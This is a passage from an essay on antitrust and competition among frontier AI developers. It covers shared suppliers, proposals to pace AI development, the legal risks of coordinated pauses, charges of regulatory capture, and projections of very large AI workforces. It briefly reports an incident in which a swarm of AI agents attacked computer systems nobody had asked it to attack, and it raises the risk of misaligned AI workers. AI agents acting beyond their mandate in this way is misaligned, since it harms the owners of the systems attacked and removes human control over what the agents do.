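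Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor that controlled both companies would want them to charge the monopoly price, but Microsoft controls neither. Index funds create a weaker link, because many people who own shares in Google's parent company and Microsoft through them can now own Anthropic the same way. These investors might prefer less competition, but the companies' managers won't necessarily reduce it, especially at Anthropic, where the founders hold a majority of the votes on ordinary matters.

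### Shared suppliers

Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that several competing models may depend on the same cloud company, chip supplier or sales platform. Customers can then choose among models, but one supplier can affect the price and availability of all of them.

A shared supplier with no competitors could even push prices above what a monopolist would charge. Suppose one company sold all the compute to both firms in the example, at a single price per unit. It would earn the most by charging 60 for compute that costs it 20. The two firms would then add their own margin, and customers would pay 73.3, compared with 60 if a monopolist made its own compute. Anthropic and OpenAI both have several cloud suppliers, so this risk is greater further up the supply chain, where TSMC makes almost all AI chips.

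Suppliers could also carry information between competitors. If Microsoft, which provides compute to both OpenAI and Anthropic, passed one company's plans to the other so that both could compete less aggressively, a court could treat all three as parties to an illegal agreement. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

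### Proposals to slow down together

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and that a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had attacked computer systems nobody had asked it to attack. He accepted that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

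In November, Amodei outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. He still opposed a complete pause, which he considered infeasible and undesirable.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published their own proposal on the same day. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want developers to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

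The two proposals could affect competition differently. If every developer has to wait 90 days before using a new model for research, the leader's head start stays about the same length. A ceiling on capability stops the leader from advancing until regulators or the industry raise it, and followers can catch up in the meantime. A ceiling would therefore reduce the leader's power over price more than a waiting period would, as long as followers could afford to reach it.

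Slowing down together could also be profitable. In the simplified example Amodei gave on the podcast, a developer earns $150 billion and spends $100 billion on compute, half of it for training. If every developer cut its training spending by a fifth, each would save $10 billion, raising its profit from $50 billion to $60 billion. A developer that made the cut on its own would save the same amount but risk falling behind. An agreement could therefore attract companies that didn't care about safety.

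### When an agreement to pause is legal

American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices or restrict output, under the "per se rule". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead applies these rules to four kinds of coordinated pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described in 2023.

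| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a safety test | High, because a court may see it as an agreement to restrict output |
| Shared auditor | Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and pauses when the auditor reports another's failure | Uncertain, though independent tests may help to win the more lenient review |
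| Legal requirement | A law or regulation tells developers to pause | None |

Amodei has proposed a legal requirement, while Anthropic delayed its own training run voluntarily. The limits that Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on would be riskier unless the government adopted them. The same outside evaluators working inside every company could become a shared auditor, but only if one company's failure obliged the others to stop.

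An agreement among competitors may violate antitrust law even if it has a good safety reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price when bidding for work. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thought this decision might stop courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition.

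### The lawsuit and the request for an exemption

In September, four subscribers sued four AI companies in a case that may require a court to decide how far companies can publicly agree before they violate antitrust law. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, and they built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The complaint quotes Amodei saying that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

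The plaintiffs don't need a signed contract, but they have to show more than that several chief executives shared an opinion. They also have to show harm. OpenAI released another frontier model in November, which makes it harder to argue that a slowdown had taken effect, although the plaintiffs could point to the model OpenAI cancelled in September.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that want both the exemption and more safety rules (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

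Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted also opposed an exemption, but they thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a company's plans. Such a letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the four who sued in September.

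The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. Miller argues in *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for it than the debate suggests. According to Mills (2026) in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. The exemption would help developers warn each other about attacks, but it wouldn't let them agree on how fast to develop AI.

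### Is it regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture means rules end up protecting established companies instead of the public. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, compares Amodei's proposals to letting brand-name drugmakers design an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. It objects most to restrictions on open-source AI.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei's account of his strategy partly supports this worry. He writes that Anthropic has more influence over other companies when it is in the lead, so it has a safety reason as well as a commercial one to stay there.

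California's SB 53, passed in 2025, has the kind of exemption for smaller companies that Amodei cites in Anthropic's defence. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Paperwork and testing costs are unlikely to drive out a company that can afford frontier research. Even $50 million a year for compliance would be less than 1 per cent of what Anthropic spent on research and development compute in the first half of 2026.

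Amodei's proposal that the government should be able to block unsafe models is more likely to reduce competition. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't withdraw it. A test that a closed model passes because of its safeguards might therefore block an equally capable open-weight model. Exempting small developers would protect this source of competition, but it would also let one of them release a dangerous model. The charge of regulatory capture is hardest to answer here, because the rule could reduce a real danger and also protect Anthropic's prices.

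Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Their prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill but might meet resistance from the White House.

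### Why the NSA approached two companies

Anyone who wants to control a capability that several companies share has to deal with all of them, as a dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows. *The New York Times* reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency wanted only a small team, working with its officials, to continue. Both companies had found weaknesses in cryptography and told the government about them.

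If only OpenAI had stopped, the agency would have gained little more than the time Anthropic needed to repeat OpenAI's work.

The two companies responded on 5 December with their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop people from using their models to develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. Even a complete pause by both would not have covered other developers and foreign governments. For this reason, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026).

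A government request doesn't make an agreement between competitors legal. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), a case about oil prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. But two companies can each accept the same request without making an agreement with each other. A court is also unlikely to treat keeping dangerous findings private as a limit on sales.

### An AI workforce larger than the human one

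Market power measures what a firm can do to its customers and competitors. It may miss the most important kind of power that AI gives a company. Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the podcast (and no relation to Dylan Patel), argues that a few companies may soon control more labour than all the world's human workers provide. His argument has five premises:

1. The computing power of frontier developers grows four to five times a year.
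2. The compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year.
3. Together these mean that the number of AI workers a developer can run at that level grows about tenfold a year. Multiplying the two rates would give 12 to 15 times, so he rounds down.
4. AI becomes able to do whole jobs, which he says it can't do yet.
5. A few companies keep most of the compute and decide what the AI workers do.

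Dwarkesh Patel suggests that OpenAI might have the equivalent of 10 million AI workers in 2026, 100 million in 2027 and a billion in 2028. About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and the world's population is about 8.2 billion. The table shows how long one developer would take to pass the number of human workers and then the total population, with Patel's assumptions in the first row and more cautious ones below.

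| AI workers at the start | Growth per year | Years to pass the number of employed people | Years to pass the world's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 times | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 5 million | 7.5 times | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 million | 4 times | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The second row starts lower because Dwarkesh Patel also suggested that a gigawatt might support roughly a million white-collar workers, and OpenAI should have about 5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Under that row's assumptions, the developer's computing power grows by a factor of only 2.5 each year. In the third row, only 40 per cent of the compute runs AI workers, and computing power and efficiency each only double every year.

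Electricity would not necessarily prevent this. Ten million AI workers on 5 gigawatts is 2 million per gigawatt. If chips also do 1.5 times as much work per watt each year, a gigawatt could support about 180 million by the end of 2029. If OpenAI and Anthropic took half of all new capacity from 2028, OpenAI would have about 59 gigawatts by the end of 2029, enough for more than 10 billion AI workers. With the 21 gigawatts in the lower forecast, it could run almost 4 billion.

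The fourth premise is much less certain than the arithmetic. The number of workers grows tenfold only while their level of ability stays the same. If doing a whole job takes a model that needs 100 times as much compute as today's, the number falls by a factor of 100, which would take two years of tenfold growth to recover. Extra workers may also run out of useful work or have to wait for people, machines and materials.

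If all five premises hold, the company's power would extend well beyond setting prices. A government or company now needs the cooperation of many people, who can resign, strike or report wrongdoing. AI workers might do as they were told, which would give great power to whoever controlled them. Dwarkesh Patel also raises the opposite danger, that most of the world's workers could share the same faults if a few companies failed to align their models. Price competition would do little about either problem.

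### Could others keep these companies in check?

Competition between several powerful companies could limit what any of them can do. Altman and Brockman write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If one company used its AI workers to attack computer systems or manipulate an election, competitors with similar models could help detect and resist those actions.

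OpenAI has not always emphasised competition. In an earlier statement of principles, Altman contrasted a future in which a few companies hold power with one in which people share it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* observed that he left out a third possibility, a range of competing providers. Giving everyone access to ChatGPT would spread its benefits, but OpenAI would still decide what the model could do and who could use it.

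Open-weight models give other people AI labour that no single company can switch off. If the best ones are seven months behind the frontier and the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, an AI worker running on an open-weight model would need about 1.9 times as much compute as an equally able one at a frontier developer. If OpenAI and Anthropic had 40 per cent of the world's compute and everyone else used the rest to run open-weight models, everyone else would have about 44 per cent of the AI workers. That would be a substantial check on the two companies' power, but it would weaken if the lag grew or they obtained more of the chips.

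Governments have courts, police and armies, and they can control exports and electricity. The American government used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026. But an order that only delays public release could make matters worse. Dwarkesh Patel worries that a company might have to wait six months before selling a model but meanwhile be allowed to use it to improve its own AI. Dylan Patel expects governments to restrict internal use too.

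Dylan Patel is somewhat hopeful because customers currently keep most of the value AI creates. He suggests that a trading firm such as Jane Street might make $300 million or more from a megawatt of compute that it pays Anthropic $100 million for. But he concedes that Anthropic could stop selling that compute if it could earn more by using it internally. He doesn't trust the government or the heads of the two companies with so much power, and neither he nor the host could describe a convincing way to keep it spread out.

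Rivals, governments and open-weight models are a better safeguard together than any one alone, but all three could fail if the leading companies and the government worked together. An agreement to share safety information doesn't create that danger by itself, but it might arise from a private agreement on who may have the best models, with no public oversight.

### What antitrust can and can't do

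Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings when he defended his antitrust bill in 1890, so concern about their political power is as old as the law itself. But modern American courts mostly look for harm to competition, such as higher prices, lower output or less innovation. A company that sells AI cheaply and uses most of its chips internally might become extremely powerful without causing any harm that a court would recognise.

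Antitrust law can still keep the number of independent companies from falling. The agencies can try to block a merger between two frontier developers, or an investment that would give one control over the other. They can also challenge exclusive contracts that keep chips from competitors and secret agreements to withhold models. These powers help preserve the rivalry that Altman and Brockman rely on.

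But antitrust law doesn't forbid a company from growing by building better models or buying more chips, and it can't decide which models are safe. It is also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020 and took almost four years to win a ruling that Google had broken the law. A frontier developer's AI workforce could grow a thousandfold in three years at the growth rate Dwarkesh Patel gives.

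Marciniak proposes a test of private power that doesn't depend on market share. Under this test, the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important to economic or social life and its provider is hard to replace and makes opaque decisions that nobody can effectively review. Frontier AI already meets part of this test. Outsiders can't see how developers use their unreleased models, and a company that Anthropic refuses access to Mythos has no obvious place to appeal. But for now, most customers can replace one developer's public models with another's.

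Marciniak considers competition law necessary but not sufficient. He also recommends making it easier to switch providers, funding public research and giving people a way to challenge decisions. None of these would directly limit how many AI workers a company can run for itself. A government could set that limit only if it knew how much compute each developer uses internally and had the legal power to restrict it.
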